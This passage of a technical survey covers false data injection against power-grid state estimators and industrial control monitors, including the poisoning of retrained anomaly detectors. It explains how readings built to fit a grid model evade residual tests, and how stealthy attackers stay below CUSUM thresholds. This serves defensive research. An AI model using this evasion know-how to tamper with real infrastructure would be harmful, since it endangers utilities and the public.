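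This is good evidence that robust statistics can help. It is weaker evidence that they help against an attacker who adapts to them, because the poisoning methods in the comparison were designed to increase variance, which ANTIDOTE had stopped using. The median absolute deviation can also withstand arbitrary values in only up to half of the data, and an attacker who controls more than half can make it take any value.

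Learners differ widely in the share of poisoned training data they can tolerate. SpamBayes failed when 1% of its training messages were false, whereas attackers needed at least 5.5% to move the web detector far enough for an attack to succeed. Defenders therefore cannot assume that a percentage that is safe for one system is safe for another.

### Where the proofs stop

Kloft and Laskov's bound applies not only to averages of raw measurements but also to kernel methods, which map the data into another space where a simple ball can represent a complicated region of the original measurements. The symmetry assumption may fail in that space, although the predictions remained accurate in their experiments. The proof still requires that the mapping stay fixed, that the model be an average, and that no accepted point move the average by more than 1/n of the radius.

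A neural network that retrains on new data does not meet these conditions. Retraining an autoencoder changes the mapping, so the region it accepts can change shape as well as position. The effect of one false record depends on the other data and on the training procedure, and nothing limits it to 1/n of a radius. The ν/(1 − ν) bound therefore does not apply to such a detector, although a small share of false data might still do it little harm.

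If engineers froze a trained network and updated only an average of its outputs, the bound would still limit how far that average could move, provided the other assumptions held. But a shift in the network's outputs has no simple equivalent in centimeters of water or megawatts, so engineers would have to measure separately what physical manipulation it could hide.

Kloft and Laskov left more complex learning algorithms to later work. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) extended the study of poisoning from simple anomaly detectors to a widely used classification method. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculated approximate upper limits on the damage poisoning can do to learners that remove outliers before fitting a model. Evidence on the neural detectors now used in plants comes mainly from experiments published since 2020, along with newer theory on the limits of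 continual learning.

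## False data that leave the residual unchanged, 2009 to 2026

The attackers in the previous section had to change a detector before they could evade it. In 2009, the computer scientists Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed that some false readings can pass the power grid's residual test without any change to the test. These readings pass however large the error, because they fit the model of the grid exactly. Liu and colleagues called this attack false data injection, a term that researchers now apply more broadly.

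### Errors that fit the model

In the linear model z = Hx + e, suppose an attacker adds some amount to each reading, and let a be the list of those amounts. The test cannot detect them if a = Hc, where c is any set of changes in the state variables. These are exactly the amounts by which perfect meters would move if the state of the grid had really changed by c. The new estimate and the new residuals are

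(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The estimate is now wrong by c, but every residual is the same as before.

Suppose three meters, each with a standard error of 1, measure the same quantity and read 100.2, 99.9 and 100.5. The table shows what happens if all three readings rise by 4, and if only one does. J is the sum of squared residuals, and the 5% alarm threshold is 5.99.

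| Case | Readings | Estimate | Residuals | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 100.2, 99.9, 100.5 | 100.2 | 0, −0.3, 0.3 | 0.18 |
| All three raised by 4 | 104.2, 103.9, 104.5 | 104.2 | 0, −0.3, 0.3 | 0.18 |
| One raised by 4 | 104.2, 99.9, 100.5 | 101.5 | 2.67, −1.63, −1.03 | 10.85 |

A single false reading raises an alarm, but three that move together do not, and would not even if all three had moved by 400. Lowering the threshold would only cause more false alarms, because J is the same for the true and the false readings. Checking the largest normalized residual and searching for combinations of suspect meters also fail, because both methods look for disagreement among the readings, and there is none beyond the usual noise.

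Power engineers already knew such errors were possible, as Sandberg, Teixeira and Johansson note in *On Security Indices for State Estimators in Power Networks*. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows H can produce them systematically.

Installing more meters can increase the number of readings an attacker has to falsify, but it does not remove the weakness, because each new meter also has a reading that would fit the false state.

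### How many meters an attacker would need

Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on five standard test grids with 9 to 300 buses. Each grid had one meter for the power entering or leaving each bus and one for the flow on each line. In the 300-bus grid, an attacker introducing a particular error into one voltage angle had to control ten of the 1,122 meters in most cases, and always fewer than 40. Introducing errors into ten angles at once required between 55 and 140 meters, at most an eighth of the total.

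In each of the five grids, some undetectable error involved only four meters. The number is small because each bus connects directly to only a few others, so a change in one angle affects only nearby readings. For the same reason, a larger grid does not necessarily require a larger attack.

An attacker who could not choose which meters to compromise would do much worse. With a random 30% of the meters, the attacker could introduce some undetectable error in about 60% of trials on the 300-bus grid and about 10% on the 118-bus grid. Targeting a particular angle was even harder, and the attacker needed around 70% of the meters to succeed in more than 60% of trials on these two grids.

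In the extended version of the paper, published in 2011, Liu and colleagues also consider attackers whose meters do not allow an exact fit. These attackers can still use some of the margin that the alarm threshold leaves for ordinary noise, but the error they can cause is limited, unlike with an exact fit. The limit tends to be higher in large grids. In simulations where attackers controlled up to a tenth of the meters, it was on average more than ten times as high in the 300-bus grid as in the 9-bus grid.

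The 2009 version warned that undetected errors could grow in later calculations and have catastrophic effects. The 2011 version instead concludes that the attacks "do not pose immediate threats to our power grids." It gives several reasons. An attacker must know the grid's current connections, which change often because of maintenance and unexpected outages and are normally known only to the control center. Many of the meters are in substations with protection against intruders. Experienced operators may notice problems that the software misses. The linear model also becomes inaccurate for large grids, so an attack based on it may have limited effect.

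### Protecting a set of meters

Researchers first responded to the attacks of Liu and colleagues by looking for meters that defenders should protect. Bobba, Rogers and colleagues (2010), in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, proved that protecting a set of "basic measurements", which contains just enough measurements to determine the state of the grid, is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks.

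If the protected readings determine the whole state, an attacker can't introduce a false state without changing at least one of them, which the protection prevents. If they leave part of the state undetermined, some false state is consistent with all of them, and an attacker who controls the other meters could make the remaining readings fit that state too. Complete protection therefore requires at least as many secure measurements as there are unknowns. In the 300-bus grid, that is 300 of 1,122 measurements, or about 27%.

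The three-meter example has one unknown, so one protected meter is enough. Suppose the first meter is secure and still reads 100.2, while the other two rise by 4 to 103.9 and 104.5. J is 10.85, so the test raises an alarm. But the standard procedure would then discard the protected meter's reading, just as it discarded the only good one in the earlier example with two faulty meters. Protecting a meter helps to detect an attack, but to identify the false readings, the software must also be told which meter is protected.

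Kim and Poor (2011), in *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids*, studied how to choose which meters to protect. A large grid has an enormous number of possible sets of meters, so they proposed a fast greedy method, which builds a set by taking the best available option at each step. They developed a similar method for placing secure phasor measurement units, which use satellite time signals to measure voltage angles directly and give defenders an independent check on the state variables.

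*Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (El Mrabet and Ranganathan, 2026) reports that the North American grid has more than 2,500 phasor units. The survey also describes an experiment in which false satellite signals shifted a unit's clock by a few microseconds, enough to push its angle measurement outside the error that the applicable standards allow.

Deng, Xiao and Lu (2015), in *Defending Against False Data Injection Attacks on Power System State Estimation*, object to the assumption that defenders can protect any meter absolutely. In their approach, an attacker's ability to compromise a meter depends on how much the defender spends on it, and the aim is to find the cheapest adequate defense. This is more realistic, but it gives up the certainty of the 2010 proof, because if every meter has some chance of being compromised, so does every basic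 set.

### Ranking meters by exposure

A utility that cannot protect every measurement at once needs to know which are most exposed. In 2010, Sandberg and colleagues proposed a security index to identify them. A measurement's index is the smallest number of readings, including its own, that an attacker must falsify to change it without increasing the risk of an alarm. A critical measurement has an index of 1 because it cannot be checked against any other reading.

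Their small example has four buses and five measurements. One measurement is critical, two have an index of 2, and two have an index of 3. An attacker would need to falsify only two readings to tamper with one of the meters with an index of 2. Engineers using traditional measures of redundancy might think this meter was well checked, because its estimated value draws on four different readings.

The same thing happened in a 14-bus test grid with 54 measurements and 13 unknowns, which is more redundancy than most real grids have. Greater redundancy forced the attacker to make larger changes in total, but it poorly predicted how many meters the attacker needed. Sandberg and colleagues concluded that engineers should not use the usual redundancy analysis to judge security. That analysis remains useful for its original purpose of limiting the effects of noise and missing data.

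Hendrickx, Johansson and colleagues (2012) proved in *Efficient Computations of a Security Index for False Data Attacks* that computing the security index is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast for every large network. They also found cases that do have a fast method, including a grid that takes every possible measurement.

Buses with no generator and no customers give a grid some of its best protection against false data, at no cost, because physics requires the power flowing into them to equal the power flowing out. The estimator can treat this equality as exact, and no attacker can falsify it by tampering with a meter. Hug and Giampapa (2012), in *Vulnerability Assessment of AC State Estimation With Respect to False Data Injection*, count such buses among a grid's inherent strengths. They also developed a method that uses the network map to find which measurements need more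 protection.

### Attacks that a better test could detect

In *Malicious Data Attacks on the Smart Grid*, Kosut, Jia and colleagues (2011) found that a better test cannot always replace protected meters. They divided attacks into two regimes by how many meters the attacker controls.

In the strong regime, the attacker controls so many meters that the uncompromised ones cannot determine the state of the network. The false readings can then match another possible state exactly, and no test that relies only on the current readings and the grid model can detect them. In the three-meter example, this takes all three meters. If the attacker controls fewer, the attack leaves some trace, and a test that uses the evidence better may detect it.

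An earlier paper by the same group, *On Malicious Data Attacks on Power System State Estimation*, introduced such a test, a generalized likelihood ratio test. It measures how much better the readings fit the best explanation that involves tampering than the assumption that nobody has tampered. The researchers treated the attacker's choice as a trade-off between causing a larger error in the estimate and avoiding detection.

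Their framework is Bayesian, so it also includes prior knowledge about which states of the grid are likely, and this matters even in the strong regime. If the quantity in the three-meter example had stayed between 99 and 101 for a month, an estimate of 104.2 would be suspicious even though all three meters agreed. Prior knowledge can reveal an attack that the residuals cannot, but only if it comes from data the attacker has not influenced. Even then, it cannot rule out a real change in the grid.

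### A trial on control-room software

The first studies used simplified models, so they did not show how the software in a real control room would respond. Teixeira, Dán and colleagues tested this at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm in *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System* (2010). They used state-of-the-art control-room software and its bundled virtual network, which had 14 substations, 27 buses and 40 branches. The software solved the full nonlinear equations and checked the largest normalized residual.

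The researchers targeted the measured flow on a line between two substations, with a nominal value of 260 megawatts. When they changed only that reading, the software missed errors of up to 20 megawatts but detected and removed the reading once the error exceeded 30. They then changed seven readings from five substations together so that the false values fit a linear model of the network. The true flow was −14.8 megawatts, with the minus sign indicating its direction.

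| Error added to the target reading (MW) | Estimated flow (MW) | Bad-data alarms | Contingency warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −14.8 | 0 | 2 |
| 50 | 36.2 | 0 | 2 |
| 100 | 86.7 | 0 | 10 |
| 150 | 137.5 | 0 | 27 |
| 200 | no solution | – | – |

An error of more than half the line's nominal flow caused no bad-data alarm. When the error reached 200 megawatts, the estimator failed to reach a solution, which an operator would presumably notice. The researchers had expected the linear model to fail much sooner because it ignored the current state of the network and several of its electrical properties.

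The last column counts warnings from contingency analysis, which simulates the loss of each component in turn and reports any that would cause an overload. These warnings show that something has changed, but they suggest a problem with the grid rather than its meters, so an operator might respond by rerouting power that was flowing normally.

The team also calculated security indices for this network. About a third of the measurements had an index of 3 or 4, and another third had an index between 6 and 10. The rest either had an index above 20 or could not be changed without detection. When the team recalculated the indices as if every possible measurement were available, the values rose, but none of the vulnerable measurements became fully safe.

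The trial is good evidence that commercial software had the weakness predicted in theory. It doesn't show how hard it would be for an attacker to reach the readings, because the researchers changed them directly in the software's database. Teixeira and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker has detailed knowledge and access to several substations, and that someone with those resources could probably do more damage in other ways.

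### What the attacker has to know

A real grid is nonlinear, which makes it harder for false readings to fit exactly. On a lossless line, power is proportional to the sine of the difference between the voltage angles at the two ends, so the flow has a theoretical maximum, which the linear model ignores. Raising the angle difference from 0 to 10 degrees adds 17% of that maximum, while raising it from 30 to 40 degrees adds only 14%. False readings that fit at one operating point may therefore not fit at another.

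Using nonlinear equations requires more of the attacker but does not remove the weakness. If the false readings match what the equations predict for another possible state, the residuals contain only the usual noise. To produce such readings, the attacker needs a map of the grid and a good estimate of its current state. El Mrabet and Ranganathan consider this an advantage for the operator, because attackers would struggle in practice to obtain the same estimate as the control center.

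Teixeira, Amin and colleagues (2010) analyzed attackers whose model of the grid is incomplete or out of date. The study of control-room software includes a related proof for the linear model. Under certain conditions, readings that fit before a change in the grid still fit afterwards, provided the change does not affect the flow meters involved. Maintenance in one part of the network may therefore not protect against an attack in a distant part.

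In *Partial grid false data injection attacks against state estimation*, Margossian, Sayed and colleagues (2019) found that knowing one section of a grid can be enough to attack that section undetectably, and illustrated this on the 14-bus test grid. El Mrabet and Ranganathan also cite designs for "blind" attacks that require little or no knowledge of how the grid is connected. These results weaken Liu and colleagues' caveat about what the attacker must know, although the attacker still needs to control the relevant meters. They are also one reason some defenders propose deliberately changing the grid's electrical properties, so that an attacker's information goes out of date.

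### From a wrong estimate to physical damage

A false estimate does no physical harm until someone acts on it. Grid operators usually follow the N-1 rule, which requires the network to be able to lose any one line, transformer or generator without overloading the rest. In *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argue that the spare capacity this requires prevents most of the damage false data could cause.

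Researchers simulated an artificial grid the size of the one in Texas, with 2,000 buses, 3,210 branches and 432 generators. After each state estimate, the simulated control center checked the effects of possible outages and then chose the cheapest combination of generator outputs that met the N-1 rule. Earlier studies, which left out much of this process, had predicted that false data could lead operators to overload lines. Attacks designed using the simpler process caused no overloads in this simulation, even at the hour of highest demand.

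The researchers then assumed an attacker who knew every detail of the control center's procedures. In tests on the five most heavily loaded branches, this attacker still could not overload a line while the whole network was in service, even when the false data could shift the apparent demand at a bus by up to 90%.

The attacker could, however, remove part of the safety margin. Before the attack, 25 branches would have come close to their limits after some outage. The false data led the control center to change generation so that 8 of the 25 would exceed their limits if the corresponding outage occurred, mostly by less than 10%. In one case, the operator's screen would have shown no problems, but an outage would have overloaded five branches, the worst by 12%.

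Such an attack would also be very large. In one example, the attacker had to falsify the state of 250 buses and control the measurements in an area of more than 800 buses, almost half the grid. To cause an actual overload, the attacker would still have to disconnect a line or wait for one to fail. Chu and colleagues observe that someone able to disconnect lines could cause a blackout without falsifying any data.

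This study makes a strong case that a wrong estimate does not lead directly to a blackout. Its main limitation is that it used only one artificial grid, which had plenty of spare capacity. Even at peak demand, the most heavily loaded branch carried less than 77% of its rating. A grid that ran closer to its limits might be easier to overload. The study also measures only overloads, but false data could affect electricity prices or operating costs at a smaller scale.

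*Vulnerability Assessment of N-1 Reliable Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks*, an earlier paper by the same group (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), reports in its abstract that intelligent attacks on the same artificial grid can cause overloads after an outage. A year later, the group instead emphasized how much an attacker would need to cause such overloads.

Liu and colleagues' figure of ten meters and Chu and colleagues' figure of 800 buses differ because the attacks had different goals. Ten meters were enough to make one angle wrong in the control center's estimate. Causing the control center to overload a line after an outage required false demand across a large region, and the attack also had to overcome safety margins that do not depend on the meters.

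### The dispute in 2026

Researchers no longer dispute the algebra, but they still disagree about how much it matters in practice. Irfan, Sadighian and colleagues, in *A survey on detection and localisation of false data injection attacks*, describe significant concern in universities and industry. El Mrabet and Ranganathan, writing in November 2026, report both the advantages nonlinearity gives the operator and the attacks that need only imperfect knowledge.

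They add that an attack can do harm even if the operator detects it, a point the early papers largely left out. Once the software has discarded the suspect readings, too few may remain to determine the state of that part of the grid. A physical attack there could then spread before anyone saw its effects elsewhere.

The evidence on both sides comes mainly from simulations and suggests that the danger to the grid itself is fairly modest. An attacker with the right access could deceive a state estimator by compromising a few meters, but causing physical damage this way would usually take far greater resources, and an attacker who had them would often have simpler options.

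### False readings in the historian

This reassurance depends on what the control center does with an estimate in the minutes after receiving it, so it does not extend to models that later train on the stored data. The N-1 margin may prevent an overload, but it does not correct the stored readings. Data historians commonly store a quality code with each reading, and a reading that has passed the residual test is normally marked good, as the three readings that were too high by 4 would have been.

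An attacker who wants to corrupt training data may only need to cause a lasting error in the record, not an overload. The attacker would then need to compromise something closer to ten meters than to half of the grid, although the effect on a model would depend on how much of its training data came from those meters and how long the error lasted.

Simulations by Chu and colleagues show how such an error could escape other checks. Their false readings changed the apparent demand at individual buses, by up to 10% or 20% in the main tests, but left the total unchanged. A forecasting model that retrained on demand at each bus would learn from the wrong values, and an engineer who compared the sum with the known total would find nothing unusual.

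Rerunning the residual test on the archive would not reveal the false readings, because they leave the same residuals as true ones. Investigators would need independent evidence, such as a protected meter, customers' billing records or an inspection of the equipment. People cannot check every reading by hand, since each phasor unit produces 30 to 60 samples a second.

The false readings may also look like drift. They can move to a new level and stay there while remaining consistent with the laws of electricity, as the readings did after the new consumer joined the Norwegian grid. A retraining loop then cannot use the residuals to tell false readings from drift.

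## Limits on detection in a changing process, 2010 to 2026

The residual test that grid operators use checks one set of readings at a time. But readings must also be consistent over time. For example, a tank cannot fill faster than its inlet pipe allows. In the early 2010s, control theorists worked out how much a detector gains by comparing each reading with what a model of the plant predicts. They found that the gain can be large, but also proved that even a detector with a perfect model has limits.

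### Comparing readings with predicted motion

Most of this work uses a linear model with two equations:

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ + wₖ

yₖ = Cxₖ + vₖ

Here xₖ is the state of the plant at time step k, uₖ is the control commands, yₖ is the sensor readings, wₖ is random disturbances and vₖ is measurement noise. C converts a state into readings, as H does in the grid equations. A is new and describes how the state changes from one step to the next.

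For a water tank, the state is the level, and the first equation becomes

new level = old level + (inflow − outflow) / area of the base

where the flows are the volumes that entered and left during the step. If a tank with a base of 2 square meters takes in 0.01 cubic meters in one second while its outlet is closed, the level should rise by 5 millimeters. A sensor that reports a rise of 4 millimeters leaves a residual of 1 millimeter, even though the level it reports would look perfectly plausible on its own.

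A series of readings can also reveal quantities that no sensor measures. Engineers call a plant observable if they can calculate its full state from its readings over time, and sometimes a single sensor is enough.

### False signals that match normal operation exactly

In *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) compare static monitors, which check each set of readings separately, with dynamic monitors, which also use how the plant's state changes over time. They call an attack undetectable if the readings are exactly what the plant would have produced in normal operation from some starting state. No analysis of the readings can reveal such an attack.

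A static monitor misses any false readings that match a possible state at each moment, as in the attacks of Liu and colleagues. It also misses interference with the process itself, since the sensors then correctly report the altered state. A dynamic monitor can detect both kinds of attack unless the resulting readings look like the plant's ordinary motion at every instant. To avoid detection, the attacker's signals must excite only the system's zero dynamics, which are movements that leave no trace in the readings. The same researchers had given this condition for power grids in *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (2011).

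In an example with a 14-bus grid, an attacker can deceive a static monitor by falsifying four meters. A dynamic monitor, which also uses the grid's motion over time, can detect any attack on the meters, however many the attacker controls, provided that one reading of a generator's angle is trustworthy. The model and the history of that angle determine the state of the whole grid, so the monitor can check every other meter against it. A static test on a grid of this size needs 13 protected measurements to rule out undetectable attacks.

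This result is less practical than it looks because the model treats changes in generation and demand as known, whereas a real control center learns about many of them from meters that an attacker might falsify. The proof also leaves out noise, so it does not show how precisely a real monitor could calculate the state from one angle measurement.

Dynamic monitors can still miss attacks when sensors are badly placed. Pasqualetti and colleagues studied a model of a water network with 96 junctions and seven pressure sensors. An attacker who could draw water from a reservoir, adjust one pump and falsify one pressure sensor could keep all seven readings looking normal. A flow sensor between the reservoir and the pump would expose the theft unless the attacker falsified its reading too.

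The theorems assume that the plant is linear and unchanging, and that the monitor uses its exact equations. They also assume an attacker who knows everything, including the plant's current state. Against such an attacker, neither deliberate test signals nor random noise removes the blind spots, although test signals can expose weaker attacks that replay old readings.

### Why the state cannot be recovered once half the sensors are false

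An operator who knows that some sensor readings are false still needs to work out the plant's true state. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) proved how many sensors can give false readings before this becomes impossible.

An operator can recover a plant's state despite q false sensors only if any two possible histories of the plant would produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. Suppose two histories would produce different readings on only four sensors, and an attacker controls two of the four. The attacker can make those two match the wrong history. Two sensors then support each history, and the operator cannot tell which pair is false. A plant with p sensors can never meet this condition if q is half of p or more.

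Fawzi and colleagues also proved that almost all linear systems with p sensors can tolerate the largest whole number of false sensors below p/2, which is two out of five or six, and three out of seven. "Almost all" means that if the entries of A and C were chosen at random, the probability of getting an exception would be zero. Real plants are not chosen at random, and they may tolerate far fewer false sensors because, for example, a level sensor on one tank gives no information about an unconnected tank.

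In a plant with n state variables, extending the record beyond n time steps does not further increase the number of false sensors that can be tolerated. The proof assumes a known linear model, no noise, and a fixed set of false sensors. Fawzi and colleagues justify the fixed set by arguing that taking over a sensor usually takes much longer than estimating the state. They put no limit on the size of the false values.

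Finding the exact limit for a given plant can take a lot of computation. The straightforward method may have to examine every combination of sensors, about a million for 20 sensors and about a thousand trillion for 50. Finding the smallest set of false sensors that explains the readings is also hard in general. Fawzi and colleagues therefore proposed a faster method that minimizes the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of sensors involved, though it may correct fewer errors. *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) still describes problems of this type as usually intractable and lists similar shortcuts as the normal way to handle them.

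Detecting false sensors requires less redundancy than recovering the true state despite them. In *Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers* (2025), the condition for detecting up to k false sensors is that the plant remains observable after any k sensors are removed. Recovering the state requires the plant to remain observable after any 2k are removed. If each of five sensors could reveal the whole state on its own, a monitor could detect up to four false sensors but could recover the state only if no more than two were false.

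A plant needs only detection to discard a suspect batch of training data, but it needs recovery to repair one. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) studies a safety check on learned controllers in mobile-phone networks. It finds that crossing the limit can make the safety guarantee fail all at once, in conditions where a state estimate would only get gradually worse.

### Relative entropy and long records

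As Liu and colleagues found for the grid, false readings need not fit exactly, because ordinary noise can hide a small change. Theorists measure the size of such a change by its relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = average of log(probability of the data under attack / probability of the data in normal operation)

Relative entropy measures how strongly, on average, the data produced by an attack indicate "attack" rather than "normal". It is zero if the attack leaves the statistics of the data unchanged and rises as the two cases become easier to tell apart.

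Suppose a healthy sensor's residuals average zero with a standard deviation of 1, and an attack shifts the average to 0.1. The relative entropy is 0.1²/2, or 0.005 per reading. With one reading, a test sensitive enough to catch the shift half the time would also raise a false alarm 46% of the time. Averaging more readings helps because random error tends to cancel but a constant shift does not. At the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would fall to 16% with 100 independent readings and to 0.08% with 1,000.

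By the Chernoff–Stein lemma, if a detector must keep its chance of missing the attack below a fixed level, its lowest possible false-alarm probability falls roughly as e^(−kD), where k is the number of readings and D is the relative entropy per reading. Any constant difference from normal therefore eventually becomes detectable, as long as the defender's model of normal operation stays the same.

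### How much damage noise can hide

*Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) used this lemma to define stealth without reference to any particular detector. An attack is strictly stealthy if no detector can do better than a random guess, which requires a relative entropy of zero. It is ε-stealthy if no detector with an acceptable miss rate can make its false-alarm probability fall at an exponential rate greater than ε.

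They then calculated the largest error such an attack could cause in the predicted readings. For a plant with one sensor, the average squared error can rise by at most d − 1 times the normal variance of the residual, where d is the larger solution of

d = 2ε + 1 + ln d

| ε, relative entropy per reading | Largest increase in average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.15 |
| 0.125 | 0.88 |
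| 1 | 3.5 |

When ε is small, the limit is about 2√ε, so an attack that is 100 times harder to detect by this measure can still do about a tenth of the damage. For some plants the limit is exact, meaning an attacker with enough knowledge could reach it.

The zero in the top row does not contradict Pasqualetti and colleagues, who found attacks that did damage without leaving any trace, because Bai and colleagues assume a plant with no zero dynamics, which rules out those attacks. Their attacker also falsifies control commands, not sensor readings. The theorem assumes a linear plant with Gaussian noise, and known equations and noise statistics. It is good evidence that relative entropy can limit damage, but the numbers in the table do not apply directly to a falsified sensor.

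The proof also shows that an attack becomes easier to detect if it changes the distribution of the residuals or makes successive residuals depend on each other. A test based only on the size of each residual misses this dependence. *Fundamental Stealthiness-Distortion Tradeoffs in Dynamical Systems under Injection Attacks* (2020) later derived explicit formulas for the trade-off between stealth and damage in linear Gaussian systems, based on how the signals' power is spread across frequencies.

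### Adding up small deviations

The simplest detector treats each moment separately and raises an alarm if the current residual r is too large:

alarm if |rₖ| > τ

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total S. It starts at zero, adds the size of each residual, subtracts a fixed allowance b, and never lets the total fall below zero:

Sₖ₊₁ = max(0, Sₖ + |rₖ| − b)

The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold, then resets S to zero. Engineers set b slightly above the average size of a healthy residual so that S stays near zero in normal operation.

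Suppose healthy residuals average 0.8 in size. The single-moment test has a threshold of 3, and the CUSUM has an allowance of 1 and a threshold of 5. If a residual gets stuck at 1.5, the single-moment test never raises an alarm. The CUSUM total rises by 0.5 each step and passes the threshold on the eleventh step.

CUSUM can also miss an attack, because a residual that stays at 1 never raises its total. An attacker who controls a sensor and knows the rule could hold the residual at almost 3 without triggering the single-moment test, but only at 1 without triggering CUSUM.

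CUSUM detects slow attacks by accumulating residuals over time, but this also makes it sensitive to drift. If wear in a pump keeps the residual at 1.5, the total rises just as it would under attack.

### Measuring the damage a detector would miss

The share of test attacks a detector catches, which is how researchers usually judge it, is little use against attackers who know the threshold and stay below it, because the detector catches none of them. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) proposed instead comparing the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attacker could cause with the average time between false alarms. A better detector allows less deviation for the same frequency of false alarms.

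They preferred the time between false alarms to a false-alarm rate because a rate of 0.1% means little unless the reader knows how often the detector makes a decision. An operator who reads "one false alarm every three hours" also knows how much work to expect.

Urbina and colleagues ran experiments on the SWaT testbed, where a controller in one stage doses the water with acid to keep its pH near 7. A pH below 5 would damage filters and pipes. Their CUSUM test with a simple linear model caught every ordinary attack they tried. They then assumed an attacker who knew the detector and stayed just below its threshold. Given enough time, this attacker could bring the pH below 5 without an alarm under every model they tested. It would take more than five minutes with their best model, which was nonlinear, and less than three minutes with a linear model more complex than the first.

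In another stage, the attacker tried to make a tank overflow by reporting a level that was too low. The controller closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 meters, and the tank overflows at 1.1 meters, so the attacker needed an error of 0.3 meters. Across 20 undetected attacks that lasted about 40 minutes on average, the single-moment test allowed an overflow unless its threshold was so low that false alarms became frequent. A CUSUM test set to give one false alarm about every 170 minutes prevented the overflow.

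The comparison between the two tests is convincing, but the figure of 170 minutes between false alarms is uncertain. It comes from eight hours of normal operation, which would contain only about three false alarms at that rate. The same rate would produce about eight false alarms a day from one tank, which a plant with many monitored tanks might find hard to accept.

CUSUM also did better on data from a large US water utility, for which the researchers calculated the effects of attacks without carrying them out. Models that used two strongly related signals reduced the possible deviation further if the attacker controlled only one. Kravchik and colleagues pointed out that related sensors often share a location and a level of protection, so an attacker may control both.

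In simulations of frequency control on a power grid, a controller that reacts to accumulated error eventually canceled the effect of false commands to the equipment. It did not reduce the lasting effect of false sensor readings, because it based its corrections on the false values. Urbina and colleagues concluded that stealthy attacks are easier on sensors than on actuators, which is a problem for plants that train models on sensor data.

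### Results from 2025 and 2026

In classical theory, the time CUSUM takes to detect a deviation of fixed size grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025) showed in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* that this logarithmic relationship does not hold if the attacker chooses a smaller deviation whenever the operator makes false alarms rarer.

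The table applies their formulas to a detector that raises one false alarm every 10,000 time units on average. Drift is the size of the false shift per time unit, relative to the noise. Damage is the drift multiplied by the average time to detection.

| Drift | Average time to detection | Damage before detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 605 | 61 |
| 0.03 | 2,556 | 77 |
| 0.01 | 5,640 | 56 |
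| 0.001 | 9,370 | 9 |

With a drift of 0.001, the detector takes almost as long to raise an alarm as it would with no drift, so the alarm carries hardly any information. But such a small drift does little damage. An intermediate drift does the most damage, and that maximum grows roughly as the square root of the time between false alarms. Making false alarms 100 times rarer therefore increases the maximum possible damage about tenfold.

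This is close to the best case for the defender, because Ramtin and colleagues assume simple random noise with known properties and a detector tuned to the exact size of the drift, which an operator would not know in advance.

Other recent papers address the same tradeoff for detectors in practical use. *OT-DETECT* (2026) proves bounds for a CUSUM-type detector over a limited period. Raising the detector's threshold reduces false alarms but slows detection and increases missed attacks. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) finds that the limit on an attacker's damage falls in proportion to the threshold. In its simulations of 1,000 randomly chosen systems, lowering the threshold to 75% of the level that rules out false alarms often caused few of them. This suggests that some plants could limit the damage from attacks without many added false alarms, although random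 systems may not resemble real ones.

*Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025) compares a new detector with a CUSUM test designed to detect attacks as quickly as possible. The new detector was more accurate overall, and its advantage may grow when the noise is not Gaussian, as is common in real plants.

Recent papers also use relative entropy to detect attacks. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) describes a detector that compares recent residuals with a stored record of normal ones and raises an alarm if the relative entropy between them is too large. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) describes a method that chooses control commands to increase the relative entropy between genuine and falsified sensor readings,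 so that evidence builds up faster.

### What retraining does to these limits

All the theorems in this section assume a known and fixed model. The monitors of Pasqualetti and colleagues and Fawzi and colleagues use the plant's exact equations, and Bai and colleagues also assume exact noise statistics. Retraining a model on the plant's readings breaks this assumption, because false readings can change both the equations and the statistics.

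The impossibility results still hold when a detector has to learn its model. It cannot detect an attack if the readings are identical to those of normal operation, and the half-the-sensors limit remains because learning the model does not make recovery any easier. The favorable results are no longer guaranteed, because the limit on hidden damage depends on comparing the data with a correct description of normal operation, and the rule that a longer record helps depends on that description staying the same.

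Retraining can erase the evidence of a faulty sensor. Suppose a tank's level sensor understates every change in level by 2%. With a fixed model, the residuals follow the same pattern each time the tank fills, and a detector that adds them up may eventually raise an alarm. If the plant instead re-estimates the area of the tank's base from recent readings, the estimate will be about 2% too large and the residuals will disappear. The tank has not changed, so engineers could avoid this error by keeping the area from the construction drawings and retraining only the parameters that can change.

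Many plants are too complicated to describe with equations, so some researchers use recorded data instead. *Security Index from Input/Output Data* (2025) proves that sufficiently varied records are enough to calculate how many components an attacker must control to remain perfectly undetectable. The records must come from the plant's real behavior, and false ones could make the plant look safer than it is. *Defense Filters for Robust Learning of Partially Observed Dynamical Systems* (2026) allows for attacks during learning, but assumes that the chance of an attack at any time step is below one half.

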